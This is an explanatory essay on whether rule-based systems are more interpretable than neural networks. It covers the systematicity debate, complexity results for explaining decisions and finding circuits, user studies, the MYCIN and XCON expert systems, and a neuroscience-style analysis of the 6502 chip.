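Gallistel and King object to finite automata for a different reason in *Memory and the Computational Brain*. They argue that a device whose only memory is its current state needs a separate state, set up in advance, for every past event that might matter later. A device with read/write memory can handle all of these events with one compact procedure.

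Suppose a machine receives a six-digit number, later receives another, and must report whether they match. A finite automaton needs at least a million states for this, one for each possible first number, and its table must specify what to do in each state. A machine with read/write memory can store the digits in six cells and compare each new digit with the next cell. For seven-digit numbers, the automaton needs ten times as many states, while the machine with memory needs one more cell and can use the same procedure.

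In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that giving a Turing machine more tape leaves its program unchanged, whereas adding units to a network changes the connections and therefore the structure of the computation.

The argument is right about tables but only partly right about networks. Six cells that each hold a digit have a million possible contents, so the machine with cells is also a finite automaton. Its advantage is that its states have parts, and a rule can deal with one part without mentioning the others. Networks can have this advantage too. Sixty units in six groups of ten could hold the number, with one active unit in each group, and a few more units per group could compare the digits. The network might need a few hundred units, not a million. It would still need a separate copy of the comparison circuit for each digit, which partly supports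 Fodor and Pylyshyn's point, but it wouldn't have to list every case.

Compactness matters a great deal to a person trying to understand the machine. Each state in the million-state table stands for one number, so the table is perfectly decodable, but nobody would learn much from reading it.

### Translating in both directions

In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind published Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer's parts can perform, such as selecting all the positions that meet a condition and combining the values there. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own place in the network's activity. Researchers can test methods for interpreting networks on these transformers because they already know the algorithm each one uses.

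A compiled transformer is a network that anyone with the program can read, so networks aren't obscure by nature. But keeping its variables separate requires more dimensions. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a compiled model into fewer dimensions, and some variables began to share them. Researchers call this superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap. It resembles the mixing of *h1* and *h2* but is harder to undo, because with fewer units than variables, no matrix can recover every possible combination of values.

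Researchers can also derive a table from a network. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav published a method that tries many strings on a recurrent network and groups the strings that the network treats alike. For the odd-and-even machine, 1 and 100 belong in the same group because the network gives them the same answer whatever symbols follow. The strings 1 and 11 belong in different groups because the network already gives them different answers. Two groups are enough, and they correspond to Odd and Even. Mixing the hidden units doesn't change these groups, because they depend only on the network's answers.

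Weiss and colleagues then compared the table with the network's internal states to look for strings on which the two disagreed. This sometimes exposed mistakes by networks that had scored perfectly on ordinary tests.

An extracted table may not match the network on strings that nobody has checked. Even if the two matched on all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 symbols, they might differ on a longer one. The table's states also have no labels, so someone has to work out that state 2 means "odd", which is easy here but may be hard for an algorithm that nobody wrote.

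### How large the translation can get

A correct translation may also be too large to use. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that for some sets of strings, the smallest recurrent network that recognises the set is exponentially larger than the smallest transformer that does, and the smallest finite automaton is doubly exponentially larger than that transformer.

Bergsträßer and colleagues use strings that contain a counter. With four bits, a string runs through the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a letter after each number, and only certain letters may follow one another. A short program can check such a string. Each extra bit makes the program a little longer but doubles the length of the count it can check. They use these strings to record the steps of a Turing machine, which gives them transformers whose shortest acceptable string has roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols,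 where *N* measures the size of the problem. If we ignore constants, that is over four billion symbols for *N* = 5 and a 309-digit number of symbols for *N* = 10.

An automaton that accepts the same strings needs more states than the shortest of them has symbols. If it were in the same state twice while reading that string, removing the symbols read in between would leave a shorter string that it also accepts. So a fairly small transformer can correspond to a table that no computer could store.

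These transformers are hard to analyse because they are so compact. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that checking whether a transformer accepts at least one string, or whether two transformers accept the same strings, is intractable because the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size in the worst case.

The same check is also intractable for programs in B-RASP, the symbolic language used in the proof. B-RASP is a relative of RASP, and its programs are lists of logical conditions. A person could understand every line of a B-RASP program and still have no practical way to find out whether it accepts any input. The difficulty comes from packing so much behaviour into a short description, whether in symbols or weights. The programs and networks in the proof are specially built worst cases, though, and training may never produce a network like them.

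### Mere implementation

Every finite table of rules has an equivalent network, but for Fodor and Pylyshyn this did not settle the debate. They accepted that networks can implement classical systems, but denied that such a network would be a new theory of the mind. A VAX, a computer of the time, is also a network of switches that pass on excitation, yet its programs operate on symbols. Psychologists would learn about the hardware from a network that implements a classical mind, much as they do from biochemistry.

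Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the difference they see between the two architectures with the inference from "A and B" to "A". In a simple network, one node is labelled "A&B", another is labelled "A", and activity in the first excites the second. In a classical machine, the expression "A&B" contains the symbol "A", and a single operation turns any expression of the form "P&Q" into "P". The node labels are there for the reader, so swapping them wouldn't change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on a classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. This is a useful warning about decodability, because it's easy to mistake a label in a diagram for something the network uses.

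Fodor and Pylyshyn say that a classical machine doesn't need explicit rules. Its designer can wire the rules in, as long as the machine operates on structured symbols. So if a classical mind is easier to explain, it must be mainly because of its representations.

Structured symbols matter to classicists because thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". We would expect this if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order. If each thought were a separate node, someone could have one without the other, just as a traveller can learn one line of a phrase book without learning the next. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks aren't systematic, and so are bad models of the mind, or they are systematic because they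 implement a classical system, and so add nothing to psychology.

David Chalmers replied in 1993 that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument would also apply to networks that implement classical systems. As Russin and colleagues explain, the argument relies on basic features of networks, which these networks also have. If it worked, such networks couldn't be systematic either, but Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that they can be.

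Chalmers's reply seems to refute the claim that networks can never be systematic. It does not refute the weaker claim that being a network does nothing to make a system systematic, and the later debate is mostly about the weaker claim.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson had suggested that a network might have structured representations without exact rules for them. Aizawa (1994) answers in *Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* that the units follow exact rules, and that once someone assigns meanings to patterns of activity, those rules determine how one representation leads to another. In the odd-and-even network, the rules for the units and the assignment "1 means odd" together produce the two-state table.

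Horgan and Tienson could reply that the resulting rules may not be tractable, since they don't count a bare list of inputs and outputs as a set of rules. Aizawa denies that this reply successfully defends their position. But the distinction between rules and a bare list matters for explanation, because a list with a billion entries helps a person no more than the network's weights do.

In later work, Aizawa argued that classical architecture doesn't explain systematicity either. A designer can build a classical system that can represent "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John".

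### Whether systematic behaviour is enough

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) concede that designers can build such gaps into a symbolic system. But they argue that each gap needs an extra condition in the rules, so symbolic systems, unlike networks, are systematic by default.

They also insist that the challenge was to explain more than behaviour. The simplest way to implement a language with only four sentences (aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb) is probably a list, and a speaker with the list would make no mistakes. But the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four sentences rather than only three, whereas analysing the sentences into two names and a relation does.

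This is a fair point about explanation, but it creates a problem for faithfulness. If every speaker used a list, the analysis into names and a relation would describe the pattern but not what produces anyone's sentences. Something else, perhaps how people learn the language, would have to explain why nobody has only three.

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a way to find out which kind of system a speaker has. Russin and colleagues describe his example, a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 sentences. A speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, or might know 100 separate sentences. Evans's test is to teach the speaker one sentence that contains a new name. Only a speaker who combines words will then understand the name with the other nine predicates. As with the odd-and-even machines, two systems that behave identically can start to behave differently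 when something changes.

Goodale and Mascarenhas ran tests of this general kind on a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2023. Lake and Baroni trained it on many small artificial languages, whose words stand for coloured discs or for operations such as repeating a disc three times. They wanted a network that could work out a new language from a few examples, and they reported that it matched human systematicity.

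Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the network on 100 new expressions, each with every assignment of words to colours. It got 51 right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. On one expression, its accuracy was 62 percent when the new colour was green and 16 percent when it was yellow. The network could learn a word for repeating something two to eight times, as in its training, but not a word for repeating it nine times.

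These results are strong evidence against the claim that this network is systematic. They are weaker evidence about networks in general, because the model was small and narrowly trained. Nobody has tested people on the same 100 expressions, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

### Dividing the work by level

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that the behavioural evidence no longer favours symbols. Large language models routinely combine ideas that are unlikely to have appeared together in their training data. Even in GPT-2, an early language model, about 67 percent of output sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in the training data.

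Griffiths and colleagues propose dividing the work using Marr's levels. Symbolic systems such as grammar and logic describe the problem a mind has to solve, and networks describe the processes that approximately solve it. Fodor and Pylyshyn had put networks at the level of hardware, but this proposal moves them up to the level of the algorithm, where the classical theory was supposed to be.

Griffiths and colleagues argue in part that people aren't perfectly systematic. Both people and language models, for example, are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its content conflicts with what they know about the world. A network that only approximates logic may therefore describe human reasoning better than logic does. Griffiths and colleagues also admit that symbols matter, since networks show these abilities only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language,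 computer code and mathematics. Language models also need trillions of words of this material, compared with perhaps 10 to 100 million for people.

The proposal fits the odd-and-even machine well. "It reports whether the number of 1s is odd" describes the problem and is true of every version, but we can't tell from it whether the machine has two states or four, or what *g1* contributes. When a network only approximates a rule, the rule also can't explain the network's mistakes. For example, the rules of Lake and Baroni's languages don't explain why yellow should be harder than green.

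Finding the algorithm a network uses requires looking inside it. Russin and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that a successful network merely implements a classical system. It might, but its success doesn't show that it does. If a classical system were defined as anything that behaves systematically, every successful network would count as one, but the classical theory would no longer explain how the behaviour comes about.

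Millière and Buckner review what researchers have found inside transformers. Some language models link an object to its properties by adding the same pattern of activity, a kind of tag, to the representations of both. If a text mentions a green box and a red cup, "green" and "box" would get one tag and "red" and "cup" another. In a separate experiment, a transformer trained on an artificial task learned to track variables by using its activity as an addressable memory. This kind of memory is close to what Gallistel says networks lack, though Millière and Buckner regard it as an open question whether such networks implement a classical architecture. The tags are patterns over many units, so researchers have to look for them in combinations of units, as they would to recover *h1* and *h2* from the mixed network.

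## Answering "why?" for rule sets, decision trees and networks

The odd-and-even machine is so small that anyone can say why it gave a particular answer. With a larger model, finding a reason may take a lot of work, and computer scientists have studied how fast that work grows with the model's size. Their results let us compare rules and networks without relying on intuitions about which looks clearer, although someone still has to decide which questions to ask.

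### Three questions about one decision

Suppose a bank decides on loans with two rules:

IF A and B, THEN yes.

IF C, THEN yes.

A means that the applicant has a job, B that they have savings, and C that they have a guarantor. Anyone who fits neither rule gets a no. An applicant with all three gets a yes, and might ask three questions about it:

1. **Smallest change**: how few inputs would have to change to turn the yes into a no? The answer is two, because the applicant would have to lose the guarantor and either the job or the savings.
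2. **Sufficiency check**: does a given set of inputs guarantee the yes, whatever the other inputs are? A job and savings do. A job alone doesn't, because an applicant with a job and nothing else gets a no.
3. **Smallest sufficient set**: what is the smallest set that guarantees the yes? It is the guarantor alone.

The third question is harder than it looks because starting with all three inputs and dropping any that aren't needed doesn't always give the smallest reason. If we drop the job first and then the savings, we are left with the guarantor. But if we drop the guarantor first, we have to keep both the job and the savings. Both results are true reasons that can't be shortened, but the guarantor alone is the smallest.

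The correct answers to "why?" depend only on which applicants the model approves. A rule set, a tree and a network that make the same decisions therefore have the same sufficient sets, and differ only in how hard those sets are to find.

### Trees, single units and networks

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, asked these questions about three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. The first, a decision diagram, is a decision tree whose branches can rejoin. The second, a single-layer perceptron, is one threshold unit, like the one that ran the fan. The third, a multilayer network, has further layers of units between the inputs and the output.

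| Question | Decision diagram | Single-layer perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Sufficiency check | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which we can quickly confirm a correct "yes" if we have the right hint. For example, if someone says that two particular changes would reverse a decision, we can make the changes and run the model once, although finding them might take a very long search. coNP contains the problems for which we can quickly confirm a correct "no" in the same way. For example, one applicant who has a job and is refused is enough to show that having a job isn't sufficient for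 approval. The complete problems are the hardest in their class, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all the others in that class.

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, and even a hint may not help much there. Someone given the smallest sufficient set for a network must still check that it is sufficient, which is coNP-complete.

Nobody has proved that any of these problems lacks a fast method. We can call them hard only if we assume that P differs from NP, which is an open question. We also have to assume that NP differs from Σ₂ᵖ to say that networks are harder than decision diagrams on the last question.

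The single unit is easy because its inputs simply add up. The bank's rules fit in one unit, if 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

*A* + *B* + 2*C* ≥ 2.

The applicant's total is 4. To find the smallest sufficient set, we add the largest contributions first until their sum reaches the threshold. The guarantor contributes 2, which is enough. To find the smallest change, we remove contributions in the same order. The total falls from 4 to 2 and then to 1, so we need two changes.

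Now suppose the bank uses a tree that tests for a job first, then savings, and tests for a guarantor only if one of those is missing. The applicant's path through the tree is "job, savings, yes", which doesn't show that the guarantor was enough. We can easily check that it was by crossing out every branch for applicants without a guarantor and seeing that every remaining endpoint is a yes. But in a larger tree there may be too many sets of inputs to check. Forty inputs have more than 847 million sets of ten. Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether some set of a given size is enough is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees.

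So questions about networks are generally harder to answer than questions about trees, but the smallest sufficient set is easier to find for the simplest network than for a tree. This order reverses for a fourth question, which is how many of the possible applicants would get a yes if we fix some of the inputs. The exact count is easy to compute for a decision diagram but hard for a single unit, though good approximations are easy to compute for the unit.

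Barceló and colleagues also found that, if a further unproved conjecture holds, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, which already hold for networks with only a few layers.

### Rule sets can be as hard as networks

A decision tree is a special kind of rule set, in which each path is a rule and no two rules apply to the same case. In most rule sets the rules overlap, and this makes a big difference. Take the rules "if A and B, yes" and "if A and not B, yes". A alone is sufficient, but neither rule says so, and we have to combine them to find out. With thirty other inputs left open, there are over a billion combinations to consider. (The bank's two rules avoid this problem because neither contains a "not". The worst case for an applicant is that every input left open is false, so one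 test is enough.)

Putting rules in order can hide a reason even better. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with inputs that can be 0, 1 or 2:

1. If *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 1, answer no.
2. Otherwise, if *x*₃ is not 1, answer yes.
3. Otherwise, answer no.

When every input is 1, the shortest reason for the no is that *x*₃ = 1, which is sufficient by itself because it blocks the only rule that answers yes. Someone who looked only at the rule that applies here, the first one, would give *x*₁ and *x*₂ as the reason.

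Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method (one whose number of steps stays within a fixed power of the model's size) can always find even one sufficient set that can't be shortened for ordered or unordered rules. Such a method exists for decision trees. In *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) examined nine questions about explaining and checking models. All nine were tractable for decision trees, but none was for unordered rules, ordered rules, random forests (collections of trees that vote) or multilayer networks.

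Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, found that explaining a decision stays manageable when there are few rules, even with many inputs, but that keeping each rule short doesn't remove the difficulty.

On this measure, trees and single units are transparent, but rule sets in general, like multilayer networks, are not. This supports Lipton's view that rules aren't transparent just because they are rules. Trees have an advantage because they keep their cases apart, but this may make them much larger than a rule set that makes the same decisions.

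Rules are easier to explain in practice than in theory, however. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 ordered rule lists, each with between 6 and 2,055 rules, on 72 datasets. They translated each question into a logical formula and gave it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to make such formulas true. On a laptop, the solver took at most half an hour per list to find every irreducible sufficient set and every irreducible change for every case in the data.

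The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) reports that the same is true of unordered rules and random forests, while a few other kinds of model remain slow to explain at large scale. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) lists neural networks among the models for which exact explanations ran into practical limits. This gives rules an advantage over networks, though it depends on having a computer read the model.

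The solver's answers may also be too long for people. In some of the 360 lists, a sufficient set contained nearly 16 inputs on average, whereas the average change never involved more than 2.8. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* warns that sufficient sets can be too large for human decision makers to take in, and that computing the smallest ones isn't a realistic solution.

### Finding the part of a network that matters

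The plain odd-and-even network and the mixed one have the same sufficient sets, because they behave identically. Researchers who want to know how a network works inside look for a circuit, a part of the network that still produces the behaviour when the rest is switched off or held fixed.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer networks. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on all inputs. In practice, researchers test circuits on a sample of inputs, so a circuit can pass every test and still not match the network on other inputs. Some questions about a network's internals are easy to answer, though. A computer can quickly find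 the neurons that respond strongly to every example in one set and weakly to every example in another, which is a modest start on decodability.

Even a perfect match may not identify the mechanism. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network with two inputs and six components. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of the components are 1.

| Component | Value |
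|---|---|
| *v*₁ | Same as *x*₂ |
| *v*₂ and *v*₃ | Same as *x*₁ |
| *v*₄ and *v*₅ | 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ |
| *v*₆ | Always 0 |

The two pairs cancel out, so the output always equals *x*₂. Several circuits reproduce it:

- *v*₁ works alone, by passing on *x*₂.
- *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ work together. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing *v*₂ and *v*₃ at the same time does no harm.
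- *v*₂ and *v*₄ work together, and neither works alone.

A researcher who found only *v*₂ and *v*₄ would report that the network compares its two inputs and then undoes the comparison, while one who found *v*₁ would report that it copies one input. Both circuits match the network's output on every input, but neither describes everything the network does.

Because the smallest circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues propose a more modest goal, a circuit with at least one component whose removal breaks it. Removing components one by one in a fixed order must break the network at some point, because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't. The components left just before that point form such a circuit. A search that repeatedly halves the range of possible points finds one in about 20 tests for a million components. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary components.

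Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time whenever doing so hardly changes the behaviour. The method is good at finding circuits of this weaker kind but not the smallest ones, so the circuits it finds can be interesting without being minimal or faithful on new inputs. This explanation seems plausible, though it was made after the fact.

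Hadad and colleagues try to get stronger guarantees. They feed the same input to a network and a copy of its circuit, and use a verification program to prove that the outputs stay close throughout a region around an image. On the vision models they tested, tiny changes to the image broke circuits chosen by sampling. The proofs cover only the chosen regions, and the models were standard benchmarks for verification programs, so it isn't clear how far the method will scale.

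Brains may be even harder to explain. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves that, in a formal model of biological circuits, finding the smallest group of neurons that is enough to produce a behaviour is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Adolfi and colleagues object that such results come from treating networks as general graphs, so we can't use them to draw conclusions about artificial ones.

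### What the theorems leave out

A hardness theorem describes the worst case for a given kind of model. The 360 rule lists were much easier to explain than that, and trained networks might also have structure that makes them easier to explain. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this for circuits, but nobody has ruled it out.

The theorems also measure difficulty by the number of steps a computer needs, so a problem can belong to P even if solving it takes a million steps, far too many for a person to work through. Nor do they account for whether the inputs mean anything to people. "You have a guarantor" is a good reason for a loan, but the smallest sufficient set for a photograph might be a scatter of pixels that means nothing to anyone. Barceló and colleagues accept that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and don't claim that theirs is the right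 one.

### Experiments with people

People find some symbolic models much easier to use than others. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, tested how well people solved problems with decision tables, trees and rules. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables. All of these formats are symbolic, so architecture can't explain the difference.

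Size alone doesn't explain such differences either. *Comprehensibility of classification trees* cites user studies in which measures based only on a model's complexity proved too simple. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, 69 people answered 98 questions about trees. The most important factor was how far down the tree they had to go to answer. As in the theorems, the difficulty depended on the question as well as the model.

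Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some people saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, and every version of the model made the same predictions for all but one unusual apartment.

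People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its output, so it passed a test of simulatability. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output, which suggests that showing more of a model can make it harder to understand.

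The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that, in three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The exception was an experiment in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the last experiment, some people also got a warning that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

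The participants were members of the public using one linear model, so the result may not hold for experts or for rules. Visible weights did help the experimenters, who saw how heavily the model weighted bathrooms and used this to design the misleading apartments.

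## Two rule-following machines that were hard to explain

Worst-case theorems don't settle whether the rule systems people actually built were easy to explain. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s are a good test because their makers often chose explicit rules in the belief that people would find them clear. An ordinary microprocessor is also a good test because it carries out stored instructions exactly. Both turned out to be hard to explain, for different reasons.

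### How MYCIN answered "why?"

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections, such as meningitis, and recommend antibiotics. Specialists supplied its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Slightly simplified, rule 543 is:

IF the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, and the patient is on corticosteroids,

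THEN suspect *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*.

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the evidence supports each conclusion. When two rules support the same conclusion, the second closes part of the gap between the first rule's factor and 1. Another rule gives *E. coli* 0.2 if the patient is an alcoholic, so when a patient meets the conditions of both rules, *E. coli* gets 0.4 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.52.

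MYCIN worked backwards from its goals. To find the cause of a case of meningitis, it looked for rules with conclusions about the cause, such as rule 543, and then checked whether each rule's conditions held. Checking a condition could require other rules with conditions of their own, so the chain continued until it reached a question for the doctor.

The doctor could reply to any question by typing WHY. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which the question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. Each WHY brought up the next rule in the chain:

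| Request | What MYCIN displayed |
|---|---|
| First WHY | Rule 343: without weakened defences, the patient is not immunosuppressed |
| Second WHY | Rule 395: a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not had corticosteroids |
| Third WHY | Rule 543, with a note of which conditions it had already established |

The doctor then answered no, which ruled out steroids and rule 543 with them.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that people are more likely to accept a program's advice if the program can explain its actions. MYCIN explained its actions about as directly as a program can, by looking up and printing the rule it was working on. The explanation therefore couldn't differ from the mechanism, as it can when a second model supplies the reasons.

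### What the rules left out

Clancey found the limits of these explanations by trying to teach with them. The tutoring program GUIDON used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, and Clancey expected the existing explanations to provide most of the teaching material, but they helped surprisingly little. In the resulting 1983 article, he argued that the rules lacked the reasons behind them and the strategy for using them, both of which a student needs.

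The best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth, but the rule mentions only the age and the drug. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that in 1975, soon after joining the project, he wrote an essay asking why this simple rule was so difficult to understand.

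The missing reason matters in practice because a doctor who knows about the teeth also knows when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and the drug might save them. MYCIN had no basis for making that exception. It also couldn't handle changes in the usual circumstances. Clancey describes cases of a fungal meningitis, normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area after freak winds carried the organism there. A specialist could work this out from how the disease spreads, but MYCIN's rules didn't include that information. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that systems of this type often don't indicate the limits of their knowledge, so a user would have had little warning.

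The strategy was harder to see because the authors had hidden it inside the rules. The alcoholism rule has five conditions, and they do different jobs:

| Condition | Its job |
|---|---|
| Meningitis; circumstantial evidence only; bacterial | Make MYCIN settle the broad questions before the narrow ones |
| Patient over 17 | Avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| Patient is an alcoholic | Supply the medical evidence |

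All five look the same on the page. A student might reasonably conclude that being over 17 makes *E. coli* more likely, but that condition is there only to avoid a silly question.

Some of MYCIN's ordering was arbitrary. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It therefore considered alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543), and the numbering would be the complete and correct explanation for a student who asked why.

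### NEOMYCIN

Clancey and Reed Letsinger responded by reorganising MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which they described in 1981. It keeps the links between evidence and diseases but stores hierarchies and meta-rules separately. The hierarchies record, for example, that bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis and that certain bacteria are unusual causes of it. The meta-rules are rules about how to use the medical rules.

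One of NEOMYCIN's meta-rules is to pursue any unusual causes of a disease. If its current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, it searches the hierarchy for nodes labelled "unusual causes", finds a group that includes *E. coli*, and adds the group to its list of possible causes. A low white blood cell count would be relevant evidence, but the program first asks whether the patient's defences are weak in general, as a physician might. The meta-rule doesn't mention meningitis, so a student can learn the strategy once and apply it to other diseases.

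To supply the missing reasons, a separate demonstration program related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and have weaker defences.

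Clancey argues against rewriting all the rules as causal steps like these, because doctors can't check many of the steps in a patient. They often infer how an organism entered the body only after they have identified it. Rules that go straight from evidence to disease work well for diagnosis partly because they skip the steps that would explain it.

### R1 and its 6,200 rules

Unlike MYCIN, which stayed in research, R1 was used in factories. John McDermott began developing it at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose their own components, so most orders were one of a kind, and someone had to check that each order was complete and decide where each part went. R1 did this for DEC's VAX computers, and DEC renamed it XCON.

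The rule counts up to the end of 1980 come from McDermott's *The Formative Years*. Two later counts come from *R1 And Beyond*, by Stephen Polit of DEC, and the last comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). The figures for 1982 and November 1983 are second-hand, from KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*.

| Date | Rules (approximate) |
|---|---|
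| April 1979 | 250 |
| September 1979 | 750 |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 |
| December 1980 | 850 |
| 1981 | 1,000 |
| 1982 | 2,000 |
| Mid-1983 | 2,500 |
| November 1983 | 3,300 |
| 1987 | 6,200 |

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of the rules changed every year, and Wright (1993) reports a DEC estimate of 40 to 50 percent. Half of 6,200 rules would be 3,100 a year, or about 12 every working day. Much of this was unavoidable, because DEC kept changing its products and any program that described them would have needed updating. But a program that changes so much needs maintainers who can tell what a change will do.

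*Configuration Expert Systems* (Neumann, 1988) summarises the difficulties the maintainers reported. They had trouble making sure that rules fired in the right order, because programmers had used various tricks over the years to force an order. Some rules served more than one situation, and someone who changed a rule couldn't be sure what it had originally been for.

A simplified, invented example shows how a small change to one rule can cause an error. Rule A matches an unplaced circuit board and a free slot, and puts the board in the slot. Rule B matches an unplaced board, a free slot and an unused power supply, and assigns the supply to the board. R1's programming language gave priority to the more specific of two rules. B matches everything that A matches plus a power supply, so B fires first. If a maintainer then makes A match the main cabinet too, so that it uses only slots there, neither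 rule covers everything in the other. B no longer has priority, and the board may go into its slot without a power supply, even though the maintainer didn't change B and both rules still make sense when read.

McDermott's experience in the early years was better than this. Nobody had planned for incomplete orders or special instructions from customers, but in 1980 programmers added the ability to handle both with almost no change to the existing rules. Adding a rule for a new situation can be easy even when changing an old one is not. But McDermott also noticed that adding knowledge bit by bit tends to make a rule base convoluted and harder for maintainers to understand. The 1980 rewrite removed about 150 rules just by cutting redundancy, generalising and simplifying.

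Soloway and colleagues call XCON's performance satisfactory, even as they describe how hard the program had become to change. DEC's remedy was a new rule language, RIME, which sorts rules by subtask and gives each subtask a standard sequence of steps: propose options, eliminate the bad ones, apply one and evaluate the result. It also supplies templates so that maintainers write similar rules in similar ways.

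### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

The MOS 6502 is a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple I and an early Atari games console. It is a fully classical machine. It fetches instructions from memory one at a time, and each specifies a definite operation on stored symbols, such as adding a number to the contents of a register (a small read/write memory inside the chip).

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on this chip because anyone can check the conclusions against its known design. They used a simulation with 3,510 transistors, based on a wiring diagram that enthusiasts had reconstructed from photographs of the chip. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with every neuron in a human brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall,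 as the chip's "behaviours".

They began with lesions, disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred others included some that only one game needed. Each transistor is part of some simple circuit, such as one that adds two bits, so it would be a mistake to call any of these a "Donkey Kong transistor." If only Donkey Kong used a certain instruction while starting up, the transistors for that instruction would seem specific to that game.

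Jonas and Kording next plotted tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a neuron's firing depends on something in the world. They compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen. Some transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, although none of them represents it. The program affects both their activity and the picture through many intermediate steps.

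The third analysis found that most pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, but the overall patterns of activity were far from what independent transistors would produce. Researchers had reported the same combination in the retina. This combination indicates that the parts interact but gives little information about what they compute.

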